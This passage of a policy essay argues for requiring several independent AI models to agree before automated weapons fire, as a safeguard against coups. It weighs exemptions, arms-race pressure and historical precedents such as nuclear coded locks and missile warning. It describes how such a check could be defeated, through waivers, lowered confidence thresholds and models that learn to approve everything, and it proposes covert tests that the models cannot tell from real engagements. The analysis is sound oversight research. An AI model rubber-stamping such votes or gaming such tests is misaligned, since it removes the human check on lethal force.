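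Communications mattered in Turkey too. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on television by mobile video call and urged people to go into the streets. Many did, and the coup failed by the next morning. Jamming mobile networks in Istanbul and Ankara might have prevented the call. Plotters who can order phone companies to switch off their networks may not need a jammer, but a jammer works even when the companies refuse.

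The American exemption from senior review is broadest for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The 2012 text gives some forms of electronic attack as an example. Unlike the exemption for missile defences, this one does not require an operator to supervise, an attack to be under way or the purpose to be defensive. On a plain reading, a device that jams a city's phone masts could qualify. Other laws would still apply, though a plotter would be breaking them anyway. If a concurrence rule copied this wording, the device could be used without the models' agreement.

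### Keeping the exemption small

Categories such as "defensive" and "time-critical" are easy to stretch. The glossary of Directive 3000.09 defines neither "time-critical" nor "local defense", and according to Just Security, nobody can agree even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

People can also cite the speed of a threat to argue against checks that have nothing to do with firing. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force said it would not tolerate slow bureaucracy while the threat was moving fast. A follow-up, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), describes the aim as faster approval to buy and field weapons. A drone's flight time is not a reason to speed up purchasing, though doing so may be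 a good idea for other reasons.

A weapon's name does not reliably show whether it is defensive. Russia has fired S-300 anti-aircraft missiles at ground targets in Ukraine. The exemption should therefore apply to particular engagements rather than to every use of a weapon.

Excluding human targets from the exemption is not enough either. The directive refers to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, and Scharre lists aircraft and vehicles among them, so an aircraft with 200 people in it still counts as equipment. A stricter exemption would cover only munitions in flight, which the lock would recognise by their speed, height and course.

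"Time-critical" needs a testable definition. An engagement could count as time-critical only if the ordinary decision plus the vote takes longer than the time available, as measured with the unit's actual sensors. In the example, a ten-second vote would leave no time for a second shot at the fast missile, so that engagement could qualify for pre-approval or an exemption. The slow missile could not qualify, and the helicopter would be even further from qualifying.

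This test has a loophole, because a slower vote makes more engagements exempt. A service that disliked the rule could buy slow models or start the vote late. The test should therefore use the fastest models that meet the required standard, and regulators should repeat it as models improve. The annual review that Trump ordered for Directive 3000.09 would be a good time to repeat it.

Geographic limits on an exemption should depend on what is under attack. The ship's exemption might cover missiles within 25 km that are heading for the ship or the vessels it escorts, while it is in the strait. It would end when the ship returned to port. Networked defence makes this harder to enforce because the launcher may be far from what it protects. The lock would have to check where the target is heading as well as where the launcher is.

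A government might allow no exemptions from the requirement around its own capital. The delay would matter little against a cruise missile flying at 250 m/s if radars detected it 50 km away, because the missile would take over three minutes to arrive. The delay could be dangerous against a ballistic missile or a low-flying missile that the radars detected late. In those cases, pre-approval to fire on objects faster than 400 m/s would avoid the delay without putting helicopters and airliners at risk.

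Jammers need limits on frequency, which a filter can enforce. A device that protects an aircraft by jamming radars between 8 and 10 GHz does not need to transmit on the lower frequencies that police radios and nearly all mobile phones use. Exempting self-protection jamming in that band would therefore give a plotter very little control over who communicates.

The exemption should also expire, for instance after 30 days or when the ship leaves the area, and renewing it should require the models' agreement and a written reason. Reports to Congress would help expose a gradual widening of the exempt category. They would do little against a sudden seizure of power, since Wagner's mutiny lasted about a day and the proposed deadline for reporting a waiver is 30 days.

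Software could widen the exemption without any change to the weapons. CSIS's analysts argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include programs that choose targets and direct other weapons. Otherwise, a program that controlled an exempt gun, a battery of long-range interceptors and a group of attack drones might be exempt from the rule because the gun is. Each weapon should need its own exemption, whichever program controls it.

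Finally, the rule has to apply to everyone who might hold the weapon. Human Rights Watch points out that Directive 3000.09 covers only the Department of Defense, not law enforcement, border control or the CIA. Wagner was also outside the Russian defence ministry. If only a regulation for the armed forces required the vote, a plotter could avoid it by transferring a few air-defence vehicles to another agency. The lock and its limits would therefore have to stay on the vehicle after a transfer.

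## Would competition remove the requirement?

The claim that military competition would remove a concurrence requirement rests on four premises:

1. Agreement among several AI models takes longer than some engagements allow.
2. The side that decides more slowly loses more.
3. Militaries can see this and will respond by dropping the vote.
4. Nothing else holds the vote in place.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be 41 percent. Even if the argument fails, the rule could disappear for another reason, such as a president who wants weapons that fire whenever ordered to.

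The earlier timings showed that agreement takes too long in some engagements, mainly when the voting models are large ones that reason for ten seconds rather than small image detectors that take about 20 milliseconds. Pressure for speed is therefore much more likely to make a military drop the large models than abandon voting. A vote among the small detectors could still protect airliners, but it would do little to stop a coup, because the large models are the best able to judge an order.

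### Does the slower side lose more?

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that speed will push militaries towards autonomy. A weapon that waits for a distant operator reacts later than an autonomous one, so each side has a reason to automate more decisions before the other does. Scharre makes a similar argument in *Army of None* (2018) and compares war to share trading, where computers now act far faster than a person can react.

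This is most convincing when two weapons are shooting at each other. Suppose two tanks come into view of each other at the same moment. Each fires after 5 to 15 seconds, with every time in that range equally likely, and whichever fires first wins. If one side adds a vote that takes *V* seconds, up to ten, its chance of firing first is

½(1 − *V*/10)².

| Length of the vote | Chance of firing first |
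|---|---|
| No vote | 50% |
| 20 ms | 49.8% |
| 1 s | 40.5% |
| 3 s | 24.5% |
| 10 s | 0% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a delay that would hardly matter on a ship could lead to the loss of many tanks. If the other side added the same delay, the odds would be even again, so the tank duel is a race between the two sides' decision software.

Missile defence is different because the missile's flight determines how long the crew have to respond. If the enemy's software chooses its target five seconds sooner, the faster sea-skimming missile in the earlier example appears over the horizon five seconds sooner, but the crew still have 19 seconds to decide. Faster enemy software can still endanger the ship in other ways, for example by finding it before it moves or by timing many missiles to arrive together.

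Whether a ship has time for a ten-second vote therefore doesn't depend on how long the enemy votes before each launch, so a navy has no new reason to abolish its vote if the enemy does. Arms races usually escalate because each side's move changes what the other side needs, and here that mostly doesn't happen. Electronic warfare is closer to the tank duel, since one side changes its radar signal, the other adapts its jamming, and each tries to outpace the other.

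Firing too readily can also lose battles, because it kills a side's own troops and leads its pilots to treat its air defences as a threat. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat. In 2003, after a Patriot had shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery.

In the tank example, a one-second vote causes 9.5 extra tank losses per 100 duels, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents about that many friendly-fire losses over the same period. It might have been worthwhile in 1991, when American crews could often see and hit Iraqi tanks from distances at which the Iraqis could not fire back. Against an equal opponent, it probably would not be. Governments are therefore under the most pressure to drop a vote in a war against a capable enemy, which is also when they have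 the most automated weapons in the field.

False targets also use up ammunition. Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone weapons maker Epirus, told a September panel that crews facing a mass attack worry about running out of interceptors (Barrett 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). A vote that stopped a crew from firing at decoys would save some interceptors.

Faster decisions do not guarantee success either. According to Steckler, computer vision raised the number of targets that American forces could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding a large language model raised it to 5,000. The United States then struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, but Steckler says this did not lead to strategic success. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, calls speed necessary but not sufficient for advantage. This evidence concerns choosing targets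 for air strikes, where a few seconds rarely matter, so it has little bearing on a ship that has 19 seconds before it is hit.

### Why militaries might drop the vote

Forethought expects militaries to be cautious with fully autonomous weapons but thinks competitive pressure "could easily lead to rushed adoption without adequate safeguards". Some officials have reasoned the same way for a decade. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said the Pentagon would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

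Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a formal model of this kind of pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

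If no team knows how skilled anyone is, each of *n* teams does best to choose a safety level of

*μ*/(*ne*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Here *e* is how much a team minds losing. It is 0 if a rival's safe success would be as good as the team's own, and 1 if it would be as bad as a disaster.

Two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) would each choose a safety level of 0.5 if *μ*, the importance of skill, were 1. Five such rivals would each choose 0.2. If *μ* were 2, the two rivals would both choose complete safety, because skimping on safety would not improve their chances of winning enough to justify the risk.

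Whether rivals would keep concurrence depends on the size of *μ*. Radars, interceptors and training affect the result of a missile attack far more than a 20-millisecond vote does, so the model implies that even bitter rivals would keep the fast vote. A ten-second vote in a 19-second engagement is a much larger handicap, and they might well drop it. The model exaggerates the pressure to drop a vote in one way, because it assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything, while a war contains thousands of engagements and a military can adjust its rules between them.

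### American policy in 2026

The current American government clearly believes it is in a race. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. In June the White House complained in a memorandum, NSPM-11, that competitors were using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

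Most of this is about how fast the Pentagon buys and fields AI, which it measures in days and months. A one-second vote would not slow purchasing at all. Setting up the vote would, and several parts of the January strategy would make it harder to keep a vote in good order:

- The strategy wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. If three developers each released a model every three months, the military would replace a voter about once a month. Each replacement might share new errors with the other two, so any test of the group that took longer than a month would be out of date before it finished.
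- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. A concurrence rule that existed only in a Pentagon directive would qualify.
- Officials must weigh risks as if the country were at war, which weakens any safeguard that depends on peacetime caution.

The strategy also requires systems whose parts other companies can replace without the main contractor's help. That would make it easier to add a second developer's model to a weapon, and just as easy to remove it.

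American officials talk most about faster firing decisions when discussing Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield. At a closed briefing for companies in August 2025, the Pentagon showed slides that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). Officials did not explain what this would involve. One attendee said that the system might face hundreds of missiles from Russia or China, where earlier planning had assumed a dozen or so from North Korea or Iran, and that AI could sort through them much faster than people could.

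Dan Wald, the director of AI at Booz Allen Hamilton, said at a separate event that this might move crews from "in the loop", where they approve each shot, to "on the loop", where they supervise. He thought this could cut the number of people needed from a dozen to "two men in a can". Hiatt wants to go further with counter-drone weapons, and described people starting the loop and eventually ending up outside it. A year after the Golden Dome briefing, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that the programme's head also wanted AI to speed up decisions.

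Wald and Hiatt both work for companies that stand to gain from automation, so their forecasts warrant some skepticism. More importantly, they are arguing against human approval of each shot, which might strengthen the case for a vote among models. If an operator takes ten seconds to approve a shot and three models take two seconds to vote, replacing the operator with the vote saves eight seconds. The fewer people involved, the stronger the case for some other check, though none of these officials or contractors has proposed a vote among models.

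### What China and Russia say and do

Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes Chinese strategists who expect combat to become too fast for human minds to follow, forcing people to give up direct control. China wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Its diplomats sound more cautious, and in a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology.

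Russia has argued at United Nations meetings that each state should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control, but its actions are better evidence of what it will do. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, an attack drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Just Security cites the drone as evidence that fully autonomous weapons are no longer theoretical.

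An American official could reasonably conclude from all this that neither rival will be held back by a voting rule. Even so, the V2U is a reason to remove the radio link rather than the vote. It is autonomous mainly so that it keeps working when jamming cuts that link, and three models that fitted on board would keep working too. The obstacle would be the weight of the extra computers and the power they would need.

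### What militaries can see

Competition can remove the requirement only if somebody notices that it is a disadvantage. From outside, a ship that fires after three models agree looks the same as a ship that fires on the decision of one. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, stressed in *When Speed Kills* (2019) how hard it is for other countries to know how autonomous weapons are programmed. Rivals can read published rules, and Fudan University in Shanghai has analysed NSPM-11 in some detail, but they cannot see the settings on a launcher.

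Because of this secrecy, a military cannot confirm whether its rival has dropped the check. That may reduce the pressure to drop its own, since it has no definite event to respond to. But a nervous planner may assume the rival has dropped it, and a treaty requiring both sides to keep the check would be very hard to verify. *Racing to the Precipice* gives some reason to think that secrecy could reduce the pressure more than it adds to it. In its model, the danger generally rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, partly because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut safety and catch up.

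A military may also struggle to measure how many more threats it misses because of the vote. In the earlier worked example, a single model missed 2 percent of real threats, while a unanimous vote of three missed 5.9 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a military would need records of about 400 real threats under each rule. By comparison, the Patriot system engaged nine Iraqi missiles during the entire 2003 invasion.

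Records of individual votes would make the losses caused by the requirement much easier to find. If a ship burns and its log shows that one model refused to approve the interceptor, nobody will wait for 400 cases before blaming the requirement. The logs would also show which friendly aircraft the vote had saved, so commanders could compare those with the losses. But a plotter who abandons a coup after learning about the requirement leaves no record, so a military that judged the requirement by its logs alone would undervalue it.

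### Slow institutions

Even a military that wants to change often takes years to do it. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, including culture, bureaucracy, testing and the shortage of factories. Steckler points out that even a small change can be slow, since the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Steckler also draws on Horowitz's theory that the speed of adoption depends on both money and how much an organisation must change.

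Individual officers can also slow the adoption of AI. A defence official told Steckler that during the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The argument from competition would lead us to expect almost the opposite, since a captain facing missiles has good reason to want a ship that responds faster, but this one kept the system the crew understood.

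The captain's choice is only weak evidence that a vote would be kept. Officers who distrust new AI may distrust three new models three times as much, and a vote would have to be adopted despite all eight obstacles before anyone could consider removing it. Adding a vote means buying models, testing them together and training crews, while removing it might only mean changing one setting.

Still, Steckler also says that once the US military commits to a change, it tends to persist whether or not the change works. The Army paired Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow for about a decade, and kept the programme until 2025 even though some units had stopped taking the drones to war. If concurrence became part of training, contracts and promotion, the same tendency might protect it.

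A major war would weaken these habits. Steckler expects a total war with an equally powerful enemy to lower most of the barriers, though not the technical and industrial ones. Ukraine cut the time it takes to test and approve unmanned systems from one or two years before the 2022 invasion to as little as two weeks. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong with a new system, "we simply stop using it". That works for a cheap drone, but withdrawing an air-defence battery after it shoots down an airliner would not save the passengers, so even a country fighting for survival has more reason to test the battery carefully.

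### What else could hold the vote in place

The best evidence for the last premise is weak enforcement, which can make a rule mostly ineffective without changing its text. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the office in charge of the US military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Steckler notes that in May 2025 the Pentagon also ordered cuts to its weapons-testing office of nearly 74 percent in staff and 80 percent in budget.

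Companies are unlikely to defend the voting requirement. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) interprets this as targeting companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The January strategy requires contracts to allow "any lawful use". A model's refusal under a voting rule that the military wrote would not violate either policy, but a developer that had read both documents might still decide that a model that rarely refuses is safer to sell.

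Congress is a more promising source of support. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, while also urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. Legislators can evidently want faster AI and still insist on a slow decision where a mistake would be catastrophic. The Barrier Removal Board also could not remove the vote between models if a statute required it.

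Some officers and politicians would support the vote for its military value. DefenseScoop quotes Senator Gallego's warning that weakening the existing safeguards "risks friendly fire and civilian harm". If the vote saves pilots, it will have supporters in the air force who may never have thought about coups. Their support is probably the strongest protection the vote could have, because they would suffer if it were removed.

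Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It argues that some are harder to remove because no one person controls them, and that others will last longer if they work efficiently and people understand the reasons for them. Both points apply to requiring models to agree. A lock that two separate institutions must open together does not depend on one official's goodwill. And opponents have much less reason to object to a vote that takes 20 milliseconds than to one that takes ten seconds.

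### What rulers have paid to prevent coups

Many governments have deliberately weakened their own armies to make coups harder, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. This suggests that competition does not always eliminate safeguards that make an army less effective.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq during their 1980s war. Rulers who feared a coup promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training, kept decisions at the top and discouraged units from communicating with each other. Their armies then struggled with operations that needed initiative or coordination. *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011), by Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt, also found a similar pattern across many wars, in which the more a state relied on coup-proofing relative to its opponent, the less effectively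 its forces fought.

Competition did eventually change Saddam Hussein's mind. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, more than five years into the Iran-Iraq War, he relaxed some of the controls, let commanders use more initiative and allowed large-scale training. In April 1988 Iraqi forces retook the peninsula in under two days. A ruler can therefore tolerate a serious military handicap for years, then remove it when defeat starts to look more dangerous than a coup.

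A vote would probably weaken a military much less than coup-proofing did. It would not put incompetent officers in charge or stop units from training together. It might even require units to share more data, because models with separate sensors catch more mistakes. If governments accepted a handicap like Iraq's, a delay of a second or two seems easy to accept.

However, coup-proofing protects the ruler from the army, while requiring several models to agree also protects the country from the ruler. Saddam accepted worse performance in battle to protect himself from a coup. A president with a fully obedient automated army would already have that protection, so a vote by independent models would mainly limit what the president could order. The history of coup-proofing shows that governments will accept worse military performance to keep political control, but not that they will do so to restrain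 themselves.

The people most likely to support the vote are those who fear whoever holds office next, including legislators, judges, officers and the opposition. Forethought argues that even powerful people should join them, since few can be sure they would be on the winning side of a coup. This argument is good before a crisis but becomes poor once one begins, because a leader may then know which side controls the weapons.

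### Repeal, waiver and a vote that always agrees

People who predict that the requirement would not last could mean any of three things, and competition makes some much more likely than others.

The government could repeal the rule. If the rule were a law, repeal would take a public vote in the legislature, and opponents could point out that faster enemy missiles are no reason to let armed robots in the capital fire without the models' agreement. If the rule were only a directive, the defense secretary could delete it at the next annual review.

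The government could instead keep the rule and suspend it for a war. This is the most natural response to a real shortage of time, and it can be a reasonable one if the waiver covers only the weapons that need it and then expires. American law already provides for such waivers. Congress has now enacted the 30-day reporting rule for waivers of Directive 3000.09, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, but the rule does not require the defense secretary to ask permission. In the war with Iran, a waiver granted on the first day could have gone unreported for 30 of the first 38 days.

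A leader who wanted to use automated weapons at home could also cite a threat abroad as a pretext for a general emergency waiver, and few officials would want to be the person who delayed it.

Finally, the models could keep voting but approve almost everything. A model might score how likely each target is to be valid and approve any target that scores above 90 percent. Somebody could lower that threshold to 10 percent without changing the rule that the models must agree. Kreps reports that NATO members already use different confidence thresholds for their AI systems, so another change might look routine. A military service could get a similar result by shortening the models' deadline and counting a missing answer as approval.

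Lowering the threshold would not make the weapon faster, because the same models would still take ten seconds to answer, even if the answer were now always yes. A military under pressure from delay therefore has reason to seek a waiver or buy faster models, while a military that is angry about refused shots has reason to lower the threshold. Pressure to lower the threshold could arise without an arms race, for example after one ship is sunk or because one developer is anxious about its contract.

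This would probably be the easiest outcome to bring about, because it needs no announcement and possibly no bad intent. It would also be hard to detect in ordinary use. With the accuracy assumed earlier, an honest two-of-three quorum has about a 79 percent chance of approving every shot in 200 real attacks, so a log with no refusals would not show whether the quorum was honest. If the rule required unanimity, an honest vote would block about 12 of the 200 shots, and a log with no refusals would be a clear warning.

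Kreps recommends that allies standardise their thresholds and that every AI recommendation carry a record of the model version, the threshold and the evidence behind it. These records would show when somebody had changed a setting, but not whether a new model had learned to agree. To find that out, inspectors would have to test the models with shots they ought to refuse, such as replayed tracks of airliners or forged orders to attack a parliament, and the models would have to be unable to tell the tests from real engagements. If the vote came to block only half of such shots, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten independent tests.

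## What happened to earlier checks that cost time

People have dropped some safety checks to save time, but they have also kept others for decades and added new ones. Stock trading, nuclear weapons, missile warning and Patriot all provide examples. None of these involved AI models, so they can only show what happened to comparable checks under competition.

### Stockbrokers' risk checks

The clearest case of competition removing a check comes from stock trading, where firms measure delay precisely. A firm that doesn't belong to an exchange sends its orders through a broker that does. The broker has to pay if the firm can't, so the broker's computers normally check each order first, including whether the firm can afford it and whether the price looks like a typing mistake.

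By 2009 many brokers let fast traders skip these checks, a practice known as naked access. The research firm Aite Group estimated that it accounted for 38 percent of US share trading. Aite put the time for a trade at 250 to 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) without the broker's systems and 550 to 750 with them. The systems roughly doubled the time but added only about a third of a millisecond.

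The argument from competition predicts this. When two traders want the same shares, the faster one gets them, much as in the tank duel described earlier. A broker who insisted on the checks risked losing customers to one who skipped them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, ended the practice with a rule it adopted in November 2010. Brokers must now check every order before it reaches the exchange, and must control the checks themselves. Some firms objected to the delay, but the rule applied to all brokers, so rivals could not get ahead of a trader by skipping the checks.

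Engineers then removed most of the delay by moving the checks from ordinary software to specialised chips. In 2011 the British company Fixnetix announced a chip that it said could check and prepare an order in 740 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), about 1/400 of the delay traders had been avoiding two years earlier.

Some brokers still broke the rule. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's checks had been inadequate and fined it $12 million, the first penalty under the rule. In 2014 another broker, Wedbush, admitted that it had let customers trade through systems it did not control. The rule has lasted partly because regulators look for violations and punish them.

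Brokers' checks, like a vote among AI models, run automatically before every action, but they are much simpler because they mostly compare numbers with limits. A chip could check a pre-approved set of firing criteria in the same way, but that method could not make a large model's ten seconds of reasoning 400 times faster. The bigger difference is that the SEC could impose the delay on all competing brokers, while no regulator can impose one on two armies at war.

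### Two people and a coded lock

The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone is near a nuclear weapon or its controls, so that each can watch the other. It also applies to launching a Minuteman, the American land-based nuclear missile. The missile must first be enabled with a code, a step that Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a gun. The two-person crew must then give a "launch vote".

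According to public accounts of the system, a launch normally takes votes from two separate control centres. If only one centre votes, a timer starts, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre cancels the order. The designers added this default to the quorum so that a single surviving crew could still retaliate. Turning the keys takes seconds, and former launch officers have said the whole job takes about a minute.

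Coded locks, which the military calls permissive action links, met more resistance. In 1960 inspectors from Congress found allied aircraft in Europe ready to take off with American nuclear weapons, guarded by a single young American with a rifle. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". When communications work, a lock delays the use of a weapon only by the time it takes to enter a code, which can arrive in the same message as the order. The crew cannot use the weapon if that message never arrives.

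Officers came to accept the locks partly because, in a crisis, they could spread locked weapons across more bases, where an enemy would find them harder to destroy, without losing control of them. Even so, installation was slow. When two NATO allies, apparently Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no coded lock.

A lock can also be installed but provide no protection. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later a researcher at Princeton, said that until 1977 the unlocking code at every launch centre was eight zeros and that the crews knew it. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the Pentagon replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

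Blair (2015) answered with extracts from the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual requires the code switches to be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for changing them. The 1978 checklist includes a step for entering an unlock code. The phrase "under normal conditions" leaves some doubt about wartime, where the claim depends on the step missing from the 1973 checklist and on the memories of Blair and other crew members.

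Where the code was kept matters more than its exact digits. Blair also quotes the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes ending the launch centres' ability to launch independently by "removing the launch enable code". Until then, the crews had the code, whatever it was, and the evidence on this point strongly favours Blair.

The change came from Strategic Air Command's wish to save money, not from an accident or a new fear of rogue crews. The command wanted to employ fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one crew member nap on duty. That broke the two-person rule, which crews had already been breaking, according to Blair. A real lock made up for this, allowing the command to relax the more expensive two-person check.

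Ballistic missile submarines went without such a lock until the late 1990s. The Navy had reasonable grounds for this. Nobody was likely to steal a missile from a submarine at sea, and a submarine might not receive a code if an attack had destroyed the transmitters. Launching already required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. Pride was also a factor. An article published by the Naval Submarine League complained that people who wanted the locks did not understand the term "special trust and confidence".

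A committee led by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, which reported to the defense secretary in 1992, overcame this resistance. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon followed the committee's advice on submarine locks and finished the work in 1996 or 1997. The timing fits the argument from competition, because the United States accepted the locks when it felt less need to hurry. The committee believed that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared.

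The committee also considered devices that could destroy a missile after launch. These would work like the design in which an interceptor flies while the models vote. According to NTI, little public information exists about what became of this idea.

These controls are a weaker precedent for a vote among AI models than they look. A launch crew checks that an order is genuine but doesn't judge whether the target is sensible, and a coded lock checks only that the code is correct. Both make it harder for subordinates to fire without the president's authorization, so presidents have had good reason to support them.

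### Waiting for a second kind of sensor

American missile warning is a closer match because it checks whether separate sources of evidence agree. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars then look for the missile itself. Heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, so something that causes an error in one sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. Using two kinds of sensor this way is usually called dual phenomenology.

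The time available for a check depends on where the missile starts. An intercontinental missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and radars would detect it several minutes after satellites did. A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave far less time. During one false alarm, a radar indicated a submarine missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* reports that the White House aide William Odom later said the alarm had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

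Officers regularly dismissed false signals. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences in the 18 months to June 1980 that assessed detections of possible threats to North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to the next level of conference, which brings in more senior officers. The highest-level conference, which includes the president, had never met.

One of the four came on 9 November 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces an account by Robert Gates, later the defense secretary. Gates says the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned that other warning systems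 showed no attack.

Harold Brown, the defense secretary at the time, drew a more comforting lesson in a memo that Odom forwarded for the president (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Brown wrote that officers noticed contradictions within about a minute and settled the matter in under six. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them had picked up none. However, according to records the National Security Archive has since summarised, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's memo, and Brown had a reason to make the system look good.

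On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip worth 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros in NORAD's routine messages with twos. Other command posts received reports of missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews started their engines. The same thing happened three days later, while NORAD was trying to find the fault.

In all three cases the sensors were right and the error was in the computers behind them. Officers could discover this because some satellite and radar data reached the command posts without passing through NORAD. Three AI models with separate sensors would also need separate connections, or one faulty chip could give them all false data.

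The alarms made the system more cautious. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's report with data straight from the sensors. The military added this step at the height of an arms race, even though the procedure was already short of time.

Yet in the late 1970s the same military also added an option to its war plan to launch missiles before an attack landed. Odom objected in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" for this (National Security Archive, 2019), but the option stayed. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, as saying that planners had "powerfully biased" the president's decision towards launching before the first warhead arrived. The military kept the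 check on the evidence, but the president had very little time left to decide how to act on it.

The military has chosen speed where missiles arrive sooner and mistakes are less catastrophic. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction that treats two kinds of warning differently. The instruction requires warning of a nuclear attack on the United States to be unambiguous, and still uses two kinds of sensor to judge the threat. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in the field, it requires fast warning, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". A false report there may only send soldiers to shelter, so this choice is easier to defend than firing without a check.

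### Whether faster missiles are weakening the practice

Hypersonic gliders make the second confirmation harder to get. *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (2024) warns that they limit the combined use of radar and heat detection to confirm a launch, mainly because they fly low. Tracy and Wright (2020), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, calculated that over intercontinental distances a glider is slower than a ballistic missile on a low trajectory, and that existing satellites could detect it for most of its flight.

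Ground radars have a worse view. By the horizon formula used earlier for ships, a radar near sea level cannot see a glider 40 km up until it is about 820 km away. At 5 km a second, the glider would arrive less than three minutes later. A ballistic missile climbs hundreds of kilometres into space, so the same radar could see it much sooner.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* reports that the United States is spending billions of dollars on space-based sensors to detect and track hypersonic missiles. These sensors could give earlier warning, but if they rely on heat, as the older satellites do, they would confirm those satellites' warnings less strongly than a radar would. The practice of checking one kind of sensor against another could then weaken even if no one decides to abandon it.

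China might weaken this check for another reason. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that Chinese experts want to merge data from different sensors and are optimistic that AI can recognise false alarms. It argues that this could undermine confirmation by two kinds of sensor. A single model that receives both the heat and the radar data gives only one answer, so if it is wrong, there is no second answer to compare it with.

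### Patriot after 2003

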